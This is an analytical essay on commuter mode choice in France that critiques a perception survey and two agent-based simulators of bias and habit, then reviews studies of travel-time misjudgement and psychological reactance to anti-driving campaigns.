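Of the 48 points that the car loses, 28 come from practicality and speed, the criteria on which people in different places can most easily disagree without anyone being wrong. A car is more practical for someone who lives in a village than for a student in the middle of Grenoble. Half of the drivers lived at least 15 kilometres from work, while half of the cyclists lived within 5, and 61% of the drivers had no access to a bus. Ecology depends much less on where people live and accounts for only 4 of the 48 points.

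The second test uses pooled ratings, so whether a driver passes it also depends on who answered the questionnaire. Only 21% of respondents were drivers, so the car's pooled ratings come mostly from people who don't usually drive, and 234 of the 650 had no access to a car at all. If we keep the average ratings of users and non-users but weight them by the national proportions that Adam and Gaudou give, 74% drivers and 2% cyclists, the car's score rises to about 268 and the bicycle's falls to about 259. By this test, the average driver is then right not to cycle. The bicycle's score would probably fall further, because drivers rated it lower than other non-cyclists did. Adam and Gaudou adjust the ratings to national proportions when they set up their simulator, but they used the unadjusted ratings in the rationality tests.

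### Ignoring the weak point

About a fifth of the cyclists, drivers and walkers, and half of the bus users, had not chosen the mode that was best by their own ratings. Overrating the chosen mode can't explain this, because the ratings already include any exaggeration. Adam therefore tried halo bias, in which people ignore the weak points of their choice, which changes their priorities but leaves their ratings the same.

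The rule comes from an earlier paper, *Simulating the impact of cognitive biases on the mobility transition*, which presents simple online simulators meant to make people aware of their biases. For each respondent, Adam found the criterion on which their usual mode scored worst, set its priority to zero and recalculated the scores. If the usual mode now came first, halo bias could explain the choice.

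Ignoring safety explained the choices of 19 cyclists, and ignoring speed explained those of 12 walkers. Among drivers, ignoring ecology explained 15 choices and ignoring cost explained 9. No criterion stood out for bus users, probably because they rated the bus as fairly average on everything. Their largest counts were 9 for cost and 8 for comfort. All the counts total 100, so halo bias could account for at most 100 of the 650 choices.

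These results are in the expected direction, because the test usually helps the mode that a person has chosen. For the average driver, setting the priority of ecology to zero and using the pooled ratings takes 10 points from the car and 52 from the bicycle, leaving both at about 226. This removes the bicycle's 42-point lead without any evidence that drivers ignore ecology. They gave it an average priority of 5.65 out of 10, which is lower than the 7.08 for all respondents but far from zero. Cyclists gave safety 5.37, against 6.20 for all respondents. To find out whether the worst criterion is special, we could remove a random criterion for each person and count how many choices that explains. If the number were also close to 100, the test would provide little evidence about halo bias.

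A factor missing from the questionnaire could produce the same result. Adam notes that it didn't ask about health. If a woman cycles for the exercise and knows that it is dangerous, the bus may still get her highest score. When we remove safety from the calculation, the bicycle scores highest, so she seems to be ignoring the danger when she has accepted it in return for something the survey didn't measure.

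It matters to a city whether drivers' low priority for cost is a bias or a real preference. Adam recalculated every respondent's best mode as if public transport were free, by setting its rating for low cost to 10. The bus gained users, but most of them would otherwise have walked. Few drivers switched, because they care less about cost. The result was similar for safe cycle lanes, which attracted walkers and some bus users but very few drivers. These predictions assume that priorities stay fixed. If drivers play down cost only to justify driving, a driver whose car is off the road for a month may start to care about fares again, and some drivers who had to try free buses might keep using them.

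### Other explanations for the same answers

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people choose the modes they like. In a hypothetical group of 100 commuters, everyone rates the bus 7. An accurate rating for cycling is 8 for the 50 who live on quiet, flat streets and 4 for the 50 who live on a steep main road. If they all rate it accurately, the first 50 cycle, the others take the bus, and everyone chooses the mode they rate highest. But the average rating for cycling is 6, so under pooled ratings the bus is best for everybody, and the test classifies the 50 cyclists as irrational. The share of rational choices falls from 100% to 50% although everyone judged correctly and chose well. The fall from 443 to 297 in the real survey therefore does not by itself show that anyone was biased.

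Adam discusses this explanation, along with differences in local conditions, and gives two replies. The first is that some of the disagreement is about things that depend little on where people live. Drivers gave the car 2.5 for ecology and 3.8 for low cost, while other people gave it 1.6 and 2.4. These differences are the best evidence of bias in the ratings, but they are smaller than those for practicality. They may also be partly justified, because the questionnaire put all cars in one category. The owner of a small electric car has good reason to rate the car higher than someone thinking of a large diesel.

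Adam's second reply is that people give less priority to the criteria on which their own mode of transport rates badly. Drivers care less about cost and ecology, and cyclists care less about safety. Drivers gave low cost an average priority of 5.63, against 6.97 for all respondents, so the averages don't imply that all drivers are really indifferent to price, which Adam finds unlikely. The gap may also have existed before they started driving.

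Experience could also produce the pattern. People who use a mode every day know more about it, so non-users may be the ones who misjudge it, for example by thinking walking is slower than it is. Bus users' slightly lower rating for the safety of buses might reflect incidents they have seen. If experience is the main cause, the pooled ratings are less accurate than users' own, because they include guesses from people who rarely use the mode. In a simulation, agents would then correct their opinion of the bicycle by trying it, whereas agents with choice-supportive bias would come to overrate it.

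Adam presents the biases as hypotheses and says that the survey can't establish what caused any particular person's choice. A choice may also have several causes that follow one another. Someone may start driving because there is no bus, and later, when a bus line opens, exaggerate its delays to avoid changing.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a change, such as a move or a first car. Suppose that a bus user buys a car. If she chose what she liked, she should already think highly of cars before she buys one. If her opinions come from experience, her opinion of the car should change once she drives it, but her opinion of the bicycle, which she has never used, should stay the same. Only under choice-supportive bias would we expect her to start thinking worse of the bicycle without having learned anything new about it. The data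 published in *Answers to a survey about perceptions of mobility* (Adam, 2024) come from a single round of questions, so they can't show whether this happens.

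## Two commuting simulators with biases switched on and off

Neither the survey nor a simulator can show whether people's opinions of cycling change once they start to drive, but a simulator can show what would happen to a town's traffic if their opinions did change. The SWITCH team used the survey to build two simulators in which the user can switch biases on and off. In one, including the biases brought the results closer to the survey. The other also includes habit, so it can help separate the effects of habit from those of bias.

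### The GAMA simulator

The team built the earlier simulator in GAMA, an open-source platform for agent-based models. It has 625 agents, matching the number of responses in the first analysis of the survey. Each agent has a fitness level from 0 to 100, a commute of up to 20 kilometres, and a randomly generated travel history. The most frequent mode in this history is the agent's usual mode. An agent that usually cycles, for example, starts with the average priorities and ratings of the cyclists in the survey. Of these, only the ratings can change.

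Before an agent chooses, the program rules out walking and cycling if the trip is too long for its fitness.

| Fitness | Longest trip on foot | Longest trip by bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | None | None |
| 10 to 90 | 2 km | 8 km |
| Above 90 | 5 km | 20 km |

Two biases can then alter the agent's ratings. One raises the ratings of the agent's usual mode. The team calls this confirmation bias, but it is closer to choice-supportive bias. The other, travel-time overestimation, lowers the perceived speed of walking and cycling. By default, each bias affects half of the agents. Finally, the agent calculates the multi-criteria score of each remaining mode and chooses the one with the best score.

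The team ran the simulator once without biases and once with both. Without biases, too many agents cycled (288, compared with about 194 expected from the survey) and too few took public transport (155, compared with about 220). Public transport should have been the most popular mode but came third. With both biases on, the four modes came in the right order, though there were still slightly too many drivers and too few walkers. The team concluded that biases can make such simulations more realistic, but that the rules for them need more work.

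### Why the better fit is weak evidence

The team took the agents' priorities and ratings from the same survey as the mode shares it used to judge the result. A good match would therefore show that the model can reproduce that survey's mode shares, but not that it can predict what commuters elsewhere would do.

The run "without biases" may also have included them. Cyclists in the survey rated the bicycle's practicality at 8.2, against an average of 6.6 for all respondents. If that difference is an exaggeration, every agent that usually cycles starts with it, and switching on the bias exaggerates the rating a second time. If not, there is no reason in the survey data to raise the rating at all.

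The main error in the first run was too many cyclists, and almost anything that makes cycling less attractive would have reduced it. For example, the simulator's default weather is dry and pleasant, but it has a setting for rain, which makes cycling less comfortable and more dangerous. Since the team switched on both biases together, we can't tell whether one would have been enough. The modeller can adjust four numbers, the strength of each bias and the share of agents who have it, but the mode shares provide only three independent figures. The 50% shares of biased agents are assumptions, since the survey did not measure how many people have either bias.

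Getting the order right is also a fairly easy test. The survey's proportions give only 26 more public transport users than cyclists among 625 people. If we assigned modes at random in those proportions, cyclists would come first about one time in ten. The team would have to repeat both runs many times to show that the change in order was not partly luck.

The shortage of walkers probably has little to do with biases. In the first run, 182 agents drove or walked. Because public transport came third with 155, either driving or walking must have had at least 156 users, and given the limits on walking, it was almost certainly driving. So at most 26 agents walked, compared with about 81 expected from the survey. If distances are spread evenly up to 20 kilometres, only 10% of agents with ordinary fitness live close enough to walk, and 25% of the very fit. Even if all of them walked, about a fifth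 of the agents would need a fitness above 90 to produce 81 walkers. In the survey, half of the walkers lived within 1.5 kilometres of work. The surplus of drivers may have a similar cause, because the simulator limits walking and cycling but not driving, although 234 of the 650 respondents had no access to a car.

### A perception filter that changes with habit

Adam and Gaudou wrote their simulator in NetLogo, another programming environment for agent-based models. They used national mode shares instead of the survey's, so 200 agents include about 148 drivers, 32 bus users, 12 walkers and 4 cyclists. Each agent's priorities differ by up to 20% from the average for users of its mode. Agents can walk up to 7 kilometres and cycle up to 15. The program randomly assigns access to a car or a bus, in the proportions found in the survey.

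Each agent perceives the modes through a filter of 24 multipliers. Adam and Gaudou calculated typical filters for drivers, cyclists, bus users and walkers by comparing each group's ratings with the median for all respondents. An agent's filter is an average of these four, weighted by how often it used each mode on its last 100 trips.

To see how one multiplier changes, suppose Lena has driven on her last 100 trips and then takes up cycling. Cyclists rated the bicycle's practicality at 8.2, other people at 5.9, and all respondents at 6.6. These averages give a multiplier of about 1.24 for a cyclist and 0.89 for someone who never cycles. The last column shows how likely Lena is to repeat her usual mode out of habit.

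| Bicycle trips among her last 100 | Multiplier | Perceived practicality (objective value 66) | Chance of acting out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59 | 100% (car) |
| 1 | 0.89 | 59 | 99% (car) |
| 25 | 0.98 | 65 | 75% (car) |
| 75 | 1.15 | 76 | 75% (bicycle) |
| 100 | 1.24 | 82 | 100% (bicycle) |

A single ride barely changes her opinion. After about 31 rides her rating is accurate, and after that she overrates the bicycle more and more. *À pied, à vélo, en bus ou en voiture* (Perona, 2023), a review of research on commuting, mentions a Dutch experiment which suggests that former drivers do find electric bicycles more satisfying once they use them. But these drivers may just have learned what cycling is like, in which case their opinions should stop rising once they are accurate.

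### How long a habit lasts

The habit rule comes from *Interactive simulation of inertia created by mobility habits*, an earlier NetLogo simulator from the project. The rule makes habits very hard to break. At the start, an agent's list contains only its usual mode, so it repeats that mode unless a random event, such as a breakdown or a strike, forces it to travel another way. Each trip has a 1% chance of such an event.

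Suppose Lena's list starts with 100 car trips, and she would choose the bicycle whenever she compared the two modes. One morning her car breaks down and she cycles. That ride stays on her list for the next 100 trips, giving her a 1% chance of comparing the modes on each one, so it leads to one more comparison on average. After 280 trips she would be cycling only about 6% of the time.

Another model from the project, *Agent-based modelling of habits in urban mobility*, treats habit as a coefficient that raises the score of the usual mode. Lena's accurate scores were 79 for the car and 88 for the bicycle. With an invented coefficient of 1.2, the car's score rises to about 95, so she keeps driving no matter how often she compares the two. If more expensive petrol lowers the car's value for low cost from 3 to 2, the car still wins by 89 to 88. If the value falls to 1, the car's score drops to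 83 and she switches at once. Small changes may therefore have no effect under the coefficient rule, whereas under the probability rule she eventually switches even if the bicycle's advantage is small. In the model with the coefficient, a rise in the petrol price was not enough to make drivers change, although better cycling infrastructure did increase the number of cyclists. A city that saw no response to a small price rise would have to wait to find out which rule is more accurate.

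### Safer cycling, less comfortable cars and unfiltered buses

Adam and Gaudou used the NetLogo simulator to explore three scenarios. They describe the direction of the changes but give no counts of agents.

With habits and filters switched on, Adam and Gaudou raised the bicycle's safety from 34 out of 100 by 5 points every 20 time steps. At first, the share of agents using each mode of transport stayed the same. More agents made biased decisions, because their filters hid some of the improvement, and more would have preferred to cycle but lived too far away. Some bus users took up cycling, but very slowly. When Adam and Gaudou erased all habits, many agents switched to the bicycle immediately, especially drivers and walkers.

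We would expect this slow progress from the habit rule. Raising safety from 34 to 100 takes about 280 steps, and by then a driver like Lena would be cycling on about 6% of her trips even if the bicycle had been her best option from the start.

In the second scenario, Adam and Gaudou switched the filters off but left habits on. They lowered the car's comfort, which started at 86, by 5 points every 20 steps to represent traffic jams or a shortage of parking. Drivers with short commutes gradually began to walk, and those living further away later switched to the bus. Erasing habits made the shift immediate. In the end, only people without access to a bus still drove.

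The number of drivers who can switch to walking depends on how the program assigns commuting distances. It draws them from a bell curve with the average and standard deviation of the surveyed drivers' commutes, 21.3 and 23.1 kilometres. This gives 18% of drivers a negative distance. About 27% of drivers live within walking range if the program sets these distances to zero, and about 11% do if it draws them again.

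In the third scenario, Adam and Gaudou left the town unchanged. The mode shares stayed stable with filters on, but with filters off, bus users gradually stopped taking the bus, or stopped at once if habits were off too. They conclude that many people take the bus for lack of an alternative, and that their bias helps them feel better about it.

The stable shares are not evidence that the model is right. The agents start with national mode shares and a habit that nearly always makes them repeat their usual mode, so the shares would stay stable for a long time even if the agents' ratings of the modes were random.

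### Whose ratings count as objective?

The departure of the bus users also depends on what the simulator treats as objective. Adam and Gaudou weighted the survey's ratings by national mode shares, so drivers' opinions make up about three-quarters of each "objective" value. The bicycle's safety starts at 34 out of 100, compared with a survey average of 46, and the car's comfort starts at 86, compared with an average of 77. Using medians may explain part of these differences, but both are in the direction we would expect if drivers' opinions dominate.

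Switching off the filters therefore makes everyone see the town roughly as a driver does. Adam found that drivers underrate other modes more than any other group in the survey does. If bus users know the service better than drivers do, the simulator replaces their informed opinion with a less informed one and counts this as removing a bias. Bus users in the survey gave their own mode an average score of 7.2 out of 10, slightly above the 6.9 drivers gave theirs, but in the simulator they are the least satisfied group.

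The weighting may also exaggerate drivers' bias. Drivers rated the car's practicality at 8.3 and all respondents rated it at 6.3, a multiplier of about 1.32. But with national weights, the objective value is already about 7.7. Multiplying the two gives about 10.2, which is above the top of the scale and nearly two points higher than real drivers' ratings. To avoid this, Adam and Gaudou would need to calculate the filters from the same weighted values that the agents perceive.

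### What habit explains and what bias explains

In all three scenarios, habit mainly affected how fast agents switched modes, while the filters affected which mode they preferred when they compared them. Erasing habits made a slow shift immediate. Switching off the filters changed the preferred mode of some bus users even though nothing in the town had changed.

Lena could be driving out of habit or because she underrates the bicycle. If she perceives the modes accurately but drives out of habit nine times in ten, then on the remaining mornings she compares 79 points for the car with 88 for the bicycle, and cycles. A month without her car might be enough to make her a cyclist. If instead she underrates the bicycle's speed and gives it only 72 points, she compares the two and still drives. A month without her car would then make her a cyclist only if it changed her opinion of cycling.

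Policies that target habits try to reach people when their routines are disrupted. Adam and Gaudou mention a trial that gave free public transport tickets to people who had just moved to a new area. They also note that many people took up cycling during the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a time. Neither case completely separates habit from bias, because people who try a new mode may also change their opinion of it.

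Habits and filters are also linked in the simulator, because the filter and the strength of a habit both depend on the last 100 trips. The simulator's graph of decisions makes their effects even harder to separate. After Adam and Gaudou erased habits in the cycling scenario, the number of biased decisions rose, then fell again as agents formed new habits. The agents were no less biased, but they compared the modes less often, so their biases had fewer chances to affect a choice. To measure each effect, Adam and Gaudou could run the same scenario four times, once for each combination of habits and filters turned on or off, and count the drivers who switch in each case.

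### Three policies without habits

Adam's survey-based predictions for free public transport, safe cycle lanes and a 15-minute city did not account for habits or biases.

| Policy | Rating raised to 10 | Where most of the new users came from |
|---|---|---|
| Free public transport | Low cost of the bus | Walking |
| Safe cycle lanes | Safety of the bicycle | Walking, and to some extent the bus |
| 15-minute city, with everything in walking distance | Speed of walking | Bicycle and bus |

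Most drivers kept driving under all three policies. Adam's explanation, that people don't respond to improvements in things they care little about, may be true of free buses. But it can't explain the other two results, because drivers gave safety and speed higher average priorities (6.7 and 7.8) than any of the other three groups did.

Access may be a better explanation. Of the 134 drivers, 82 said they couldn't take the bus and 56 said they couldn't cycle, so a better rating for a mode they couldn't use would make no difference. For those who could switch, the car may have been rated too far above the other modes.

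The two models have different implications for a city considering cycle lanes. The survey-based model predicts that very few drivers would start cycling, while in the NetLogo simulator many do as soon as they lose their habits. This is surprising, because adding a bias against cycling should make drivers less willing to switch. However, the simulator has a much higher proportion of drivers, and anyone living within 15 kilometres of work can cycle, whatever their health or the state of the roads. Its drivers also have similar priorities, so a change that persuades one is likely to persuade many others. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of the biases.

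### Checks against real commuters

Adam and the NetLogo paper both cite Perona for their conflicting figures on bus use and walking in France. Perona gives 74% for the car, 16% for public transport, 6% for walking and 2% for cycling. *The car remains the main mode of transport to go to work* (Brutel and Pages, 2021), a study by the national statistics office, gives the same figures for public transport and walking. Adam evidently swapped these two figures. The NetLogo simulator uses the correct ones, so the mistake doesn't affect its results.

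The figure for cycling is now out of date. According to *Transport de voyageurs en 2024* (République française, 2026), 4.3% of workers and apprentices mainly cycle to work, more than twice the share in 2015, while walking has remained fairly stable at 6.5%. An interesting test would be whether the simulator reproduces this growth when the user enters the improvements that cities made over the same period. The test would need many more than 200 agents, because with 200 an increase from 2% to 4.3% is only about five people.

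Short commutes offer another test. Brutel and Pages found that people drive on 60% of commutes under 5 kilometres. The NetLogo simulator starts with overall mode shares, but nobody directly sets the share of drivers at each distance. If the simulator reproduced the 60% with habits and biases but not without them, that would be better evidence for including them than the order of the four modes in the GAMA simulator.

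Adam proposes comparing the predictions with what happened in Dunkirk, which made public transport free, and in Strasbourg, which introduced a metropolitan train service. The project does not appear to have published such a comparison. *Build a serious game with Gama* (Chapuis, Touze and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the project has since produced for the general public. The player runs a city's planning department, and the simulated residents' biases affect how they respond to changes such as new bicycle lanes. Plausible behaviour may be enough to teach people that habits and biases can slow a policy down, but a city that wants to know how many drivers will switch needs the comparison with Dunkirk.

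## How far people misjudge travel times

The SWITCH team built travel-time overestimation into its GAMA simulator without measuring how large the error is. Other researchers have measured it by asking people how long a trip takes and comparing the answers with route planners, phone tracking or bus and tram records. Most people overestimate, though some underestimate, and the average error ranges from about 10% to 70%. The error depends largely on whether people are judging a trip they make or one they could make.

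### Walks to the shops and to campus

Dewulf, Neutens and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence between objective and perceived walking times to urban destinations*, studied 1,164 adults in the Belgian city of Ghent. Respondents estimated how long they would take to walk to the nearest of each of 13 kinds of place, such as a bakery or a library. The researchers calculated the actual times by dividing the length of the shortest route by an average walking speed for the person's age and sex. The calculated times averaged 13 minutes and the estimates averaged 16. Respondents picked the right answer category, such as 11 to 20 minutes, 52% of the time, one that was too high 34% of the time, and one that was too low 14% of the time.

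The error was largest for supermarkets, which people judged to be 17 minutes away instead of 9. Their estimates were close for bus and tram stops (4 minutes instead of 3) and for the post office (20 instead of 21). Some of the supermarket error may come from the map, which included small shops that many respondents may not use. A person who answered 17 minutes could have been right about her usual supermarket, even if a small shop was closer.

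The answer categories also affected the results. Nobody could underestimate a walk in the lowest category, 1 to 5 minutes, or overestimate one in the highest, more than 30 minutes. This may help explain why people in walkable neighbourhoods, where shops are close, overestimated more often than people elsewhere (36% versus 32%).

Ralph, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Is it really too far?*, found the opposite when they questioned 1,297 people at seven locations in New Jersey. Overestimates were more common in places where people depend on cars, on routes with many turns or barriers, and for nearby destinations. A barrier such as a major intersection added more than two and a half minutes to the time people thought a walk would take, according to Bloustein School's *Research* (2020), a summary from the researchers' university. Jain (2020), in *Factors Affecting Overestimation of Walk Time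 and Using Wayfinding Signs*, found that people in very walkable areas, and people who often walked, underestimated walking times.

In Ghent, physically active people also overestimated slightly less often than others (32% of the time, against 36%). A study at Penn State University found a much bigger gap between staff and students. Its sample was 253 staff and 252 students, according to the Citizen's *Walking to work doesn't take as much time as you think*. The Inquirer reports that about 91% of staff misjudged the walk to campus and 93% misjudged the bicycle ride, nearly always by overestimating, compared with 55% and 43% of students. A modeller can't use these figures to decide how slow to make walking seem, because they give the share of people who were wrong but not the size of their errors.

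### What drivers think of public transport

In September 2000, the Dutch transport ministry used video of number plates to identify drivers heading for Amsterdam and sent out almost 70,000 questionnaires. One question was how long the same trip would have taken by public transport. In *Perceptions of public transport travel time and their effect on choice-sets*, Van Exel and Rietveld (2010) could calculate the true figure for 6,318 of those who replied. On average, their drive took 48 minutes. Public transport would have taken 67 minutes, but the drivers thought it would take 98.

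| Could you have made this trip by public transport? | Share of drivers | Drivers' estimate (minutes) | Calculated time (minutes) | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 51% | 109 | 68 | 1.7 |
| Yes, but I rarely do | 42% | 88 | 66 | 1.4 |
| Yes, and I regularly do | 6% | 75 | 68 | 1.1 |

The calculated times are nearly the same in all three groups, so the drivers who ruled out public transport did not have much slower connections. However, the calculation used each area's average time for getting to and from the station. Someone who lives far from a station needs longer than this average and is also more likely to drive, so part of the apparent error may be real travel time. The table also leaves out the drivers who knew least, about 2,100 people who gave no estimate. Of these, 90% had said that they couldn't have used public transport.

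To see whether the error affects choices, van Exel and Rietveld built a statistical model that predicts how a driver answers the question in the table. They then replaced each driver's estimate with the calculated time. The share predicted to rule out public transport fell from 54% to 26%, but the share predicted to use it regularly rose only from 0.4% to 0.5%. The second result is hard to interpret because 6% of these drivers already used public transport regularly and the model failed to identify most of them.

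Ralph and colleagues found that people who overestimated walking times were less likely to walk, other things being equal. Both results are correlations. Overestimating the travel time may put people off a mode, or people who have already rejected a mode may overestimate its travel time.

### Trips people have made

People also tend to overestimate how long trips they know take. Kelly, Krenn and colleagues combined eight studies that had tracked travellers by GPS (*Quantifying the Difference Between Self-Reported and Global Positioning Systems-Measured Journey Durations*, 2013). Reported times were longer than GPS-measured times in every study, by 4.4 minutes or 29% overall.

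More recent studies have found smaller errors. In *Perceived and actual travel times in a multi-modal urban public transport network*, Brands, Dixit and colleagues (2022) matched 1,055 trips in Amsterdam with location records from the buses, trams and metro trains. Passengers overestimated their time on board by 1.9 minutes, or 11%. In *Exploring the (Mis)match between Reported and Calculated Commute Travel Times*, Valero, Negm and El-Geneidy (2025) compared the commute times reported by 7,022 Canadians with Google Maps estimates. Drivers and public transport users reported times five or six minutes longer than the estimates, while walking and cycling times roughly matched. Both teams discarded large discrepancies (above 17.5 minutes in Amsterdam and 20 in Canada), which removes data errors but also the worst misjudgements.

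Two studies that tracked people by phone found that they underestimated some travel times. *Keeping track of time* (2017) found that commuters to a suburban campus near Barcelona slightly underestimated their travel times on average. In *Travel time perception of active mode users*, Gkavra (2020) had 44 people in the Netherlands report how long each trip took as soon as they finished it. They underestimated most of their 177 walking and cycling trips but overestimated trips by car and public transport. The sample was small, and many participants came from one university, but the result agrees with Jain's account of frequent walkers. A modeller should therefore hesitate to make agents who already walk or cycle think that walking or cycling is slow.

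### Why the estimates are wrong

**Unfamiliarity** would explain why drivers who regularly use public transport judge its travel times most accurately. The New Jersey survey offers better evidence, because third- and fourth-year students judged distances more accurately than newer students. Self-selection is unlikely to explain that difference, since students don't reach their third year because they like walking. But ignorance alone should produce guesses that are too low as often as too high. Worry may push estimates upwards, since people who feared crime or getting lost gave higher ones.

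**Unpleasantness** could make time seem to pass more slowly. In Amsterdam, passengers overestimated trips to work by 13% and shopping trips by 5%. Those who rated the city's public transport 6 out of 10 overestimated by 13%, and those who rated it 9 overestimated by 7%, though some may give low ratings because they believe trips take long. Gkavra found that bad weather and physical effort were associated with longer perceived times. Waiting may well be the worst part of a trip, but Brands and colleagues couldn't check passengers' waiting times because they didn't know when people had reached the stop. They found that people who travelled at least four times a week made larger errors than occasional passengers (13% against 8%). Unfamiliarity can't explain this difference, but commuting might, since frequent passengers probably make more trips to work.

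Rounding accounts for some of the smaller errors. In Amsterdam, 68% of answers were multiples of five minutes. Without rounding, we would expect about 20%, so around 60% of passengers probably rounded. Rounding up to the next multiple of five adds two minutes on average. If all these passengers rounded up, that would add 1.2 minutes to the average, almost two-thirds of the 1.9-minute error. But rounding can't explain the Dutch drivers' 31-minute error, since even rounding up to the next half hour would add only about 15 minutes.

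Van Exel and Rietveld take seriously the possibility that drivers exaggerate public transport times to **justify a choice already made**, which would be choice-supportive bias. The same motive should lead drivers to understate their own driving times, yet drivers in *Over-reporting vs. overreacting* (2014) overstated their time in the car on the morning commute by a factor of 1.5. Justification may still inflate estimates for the alternatives, but it doesn't explain overestimates in general.

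Sometimes the measured time is wrong instead. In *The importance of understanding perceptions of accessibility when addressing transport equity*, Curl (2018) compared answers from 328 households around Nottingham with official travel times, which were usually shorter. She argues that people's own figures may describe their trips better. For example, an older person who walks slowly is right to say that a "15-minute" walk takes her 20 minutes. Google Maps also leaves out the time drivers need to find a parking space (Peer, 2025), which could account for much of the Canadian drivers' extra six minutes.

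### Signs that show walking times

If people overestimate because they lack information, telling them the right time should change what they do. For *Increasing walking in the Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta international Airport*, Fulton, Frederick and colleagues (2017) put up signs showing the walking time between terminals at four places where travellers choose between walking and riding to their gates, and counted people with ceiling sensors. Walking increased by 11 to 17%, according to the Bloustein School. Only about one traveller in ten had walked before, so this means one or two more walkers per hundred travellers.

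The trial can't show how much of the increase came from correcting people's estimates of the walking time, because a sign also helps people who don't know they can walk and people who are afraid of getting lost, and some airport train riders fall into each group. Fulton and colleagues could have separated these effects by alternating signs that gave a time with signs that only pointed the way.

Airport travellers also have little need to justify riding, because few of them ride to the same gate every day. A better test would be the bus stop at Rutgers University where Ralph and colleagues questioned students. The buses there are crowded and often stuck in traffic, and walking would often be faster. If a sign persuaded new students to walk but not those who had taken the bus for years, the long-time riders would more likely be riding out of habit or to justify their past choices than out of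 ignorance.

Showing people correct travel times can also affect their choices when they underestimate how long a trip takes. Air travellers may overlook the time they spend getting to the airport and waiting there. In an experiment in *Changing tracks*, showing participants the total travel time instead of only the flight time raised the share who chose the train over the plane from 66% to 79%.

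### From a measured error to a multiplier

A modeller can write the error as

perceived time = k × actual time

where k is 1 for an accurate person and above 1 for someone who overestimates. Suppose Lena needs 15 minutes to walk to the supermarket and refuses to walk for more than 20. If her k is 1.3, she expects the walk to take 19.5 minutes and accepts it. If her k is 1.5, she expects 22.5 minutes and takes the car. Any k up to 20/15, or about 1.33, leaves her choice unchanged.

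The ratio found in a survey may be a poor value for k, because people may not act on the times they report. A driver who believed that her 30-minute commute took 45 minutes would arrive 15 minutes early every day. *Over-reporting vs. overreacting* compared drivers' reports with when they chose to travel and found no robust evidence that they misperceived travel times as much as they misreported them. Reported times may be a better guide to choices about modes that people have never tried, since they have no routine to correct their estimates.

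Another approach is to work out k from what people do. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) uses the routes drivers take to infer how long each stretch of road seems to each of them. But a driver who avoids a road may know exactly how long it takes and dislike it for another reason. Rail commuters in Tokyo treat each change of trains as about seven extra minutes of travel, according to *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025). In a simulation, this kind of dislike belongs in the values or priorities for comfort or practicality. If the modeller puts it into k, her agents will respond to signs about travel times when real commuters would not.

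The error may also not be proportional to trip length. In van Exel and Rietveld's data, drivers' estimates rose by only about five minutes for every ten extra minutes the trip took by public transport. Take a frequent trip that lasts 45 minutes by car, and a driver who rules out public transport. By their formula, the driver would estimate about 103 minutes by public transport if it really takes 60 (k = 1.7), and 118 if it takes 90 (k = 1.3). Mistakes in the calculated times would exaggerate this pattern. Still, a modeller who uses one k for all trips should at least check that it fits both short and long ones.

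### One k for everyone, or one that changes

Suppose everyone in Lena's town has a 15-minute walk and a 20-minute limit. The table compares a town where everyone has the same k with one where k follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure).

| Average k | Share who walk if everyone has the average k | Share who walk if k varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 100% | 57% |

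If new signs lower the average from 1.5 to 1.3, the model with a single k predicts that the whole town starts walking, while the other model predicts that the share of people who walk rises by 37 percentage points. If the signs lower the average only to 1.4, the model with a single k predicts no effect.

The average should also depend on experience. For public transport, a modeller could start with the Dutch ratios and draw k from a distribution around 1.7 for drivers who rule it out, 1.4 for those who rarely use it and 1.1 for regular users. The modeller then has to decide whether k changes when an agent tries a mode.

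Suppose each walk removes a fifth of Lena's remaining error. She starts with a k of 1.5, so she never chooses to walk and never learns that she is wrong. Then her car is in the garage for two days and she has to walk. After the first walk her k is 1.4 and she expects 21 minutes, which is still too long for her to choose walking. After the second it is 1.32 and she expects 19.8 minutes, so she keeps walking when the car comes back. If k were fixed at 1.5, she would return to driving as soon as she had the car. Closing a town centre to cars for a week would therefore have a permanent effect in the model with learning, but no lasting effect in the model with a fixed k.

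Van Exel and Rietveld cite a 1988 Dutch study, which found that temporarily changing how people travel can correct their perceptions and sometimes lead to new travel patterns. But their own survey, like the French one, questioned people only once, so it can't show how fast k shrinks.

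## Reactance: when persuasion pushes people away

A sign that gives the walking time to the next airport terminal leaves travellers free to ride instead. But a campaign telling drivers to leave their cars at home puts pressure on them, and some may respond by thinking less of cycling.

### From a threatened freedom to a changed opinion

Brehm's theory explains reactance as a sequence of steps.

1. A person believes that she is free to do something. Lena, for example, can drive to work whenever she likes.
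2. Somebody threatens that freedom or takes it away. The city puts up posters that read "Stop driving to work".
3. She feels an unpleasant urge to get the freedom back, which is stronger if driving matters a lot to her or if the threat seems serious.
4. She tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to drive.

People can also restore a freedom indirectly. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* mentions disparaging what the message is about or the source of the threat. Lena could decide that bicycles are dangerous, or that the city's transport department is incompetent.

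A modeller would program each of these responses differently. If Lena drives on a morning when she would otherwise have cycled, only her choice changes. If she criticizes the bicycle, her perceived values change, and she may avoid cycling for years. If she criticizes the city, her opinion of the bicycle stays the same, but she gives less weight to the city's next message.

The first step also limits who can react. In the French survey, 57% of bus users had no access to a car, so a poster against driving doesn't threaten a choice they have. A modeller who gives every agent the same reactance will overestimate the backlash in a town where many people don't drive.

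### Measuring anger and counter-arguing

Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects. Later researchers have mostly treated it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Some ask people to list their thoughts after a message, then look for counter-arguments in the lists. Others use rating scales. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, asked people whether the message made them feel irritated, annoyed, aggravated or angry, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable. Separate questions measured how much people felt the message threatened their freedom, for example by asking whether it "tried to pressure me".

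Trait scales measure how prone a person is to reactance in general. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* uses items from a scale by Hong and Page, such as "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion". A modeller could use the spread of trait scores to make some agents more reactive than others, but would still need an experiment to measure how much a given message changes people's opinions.

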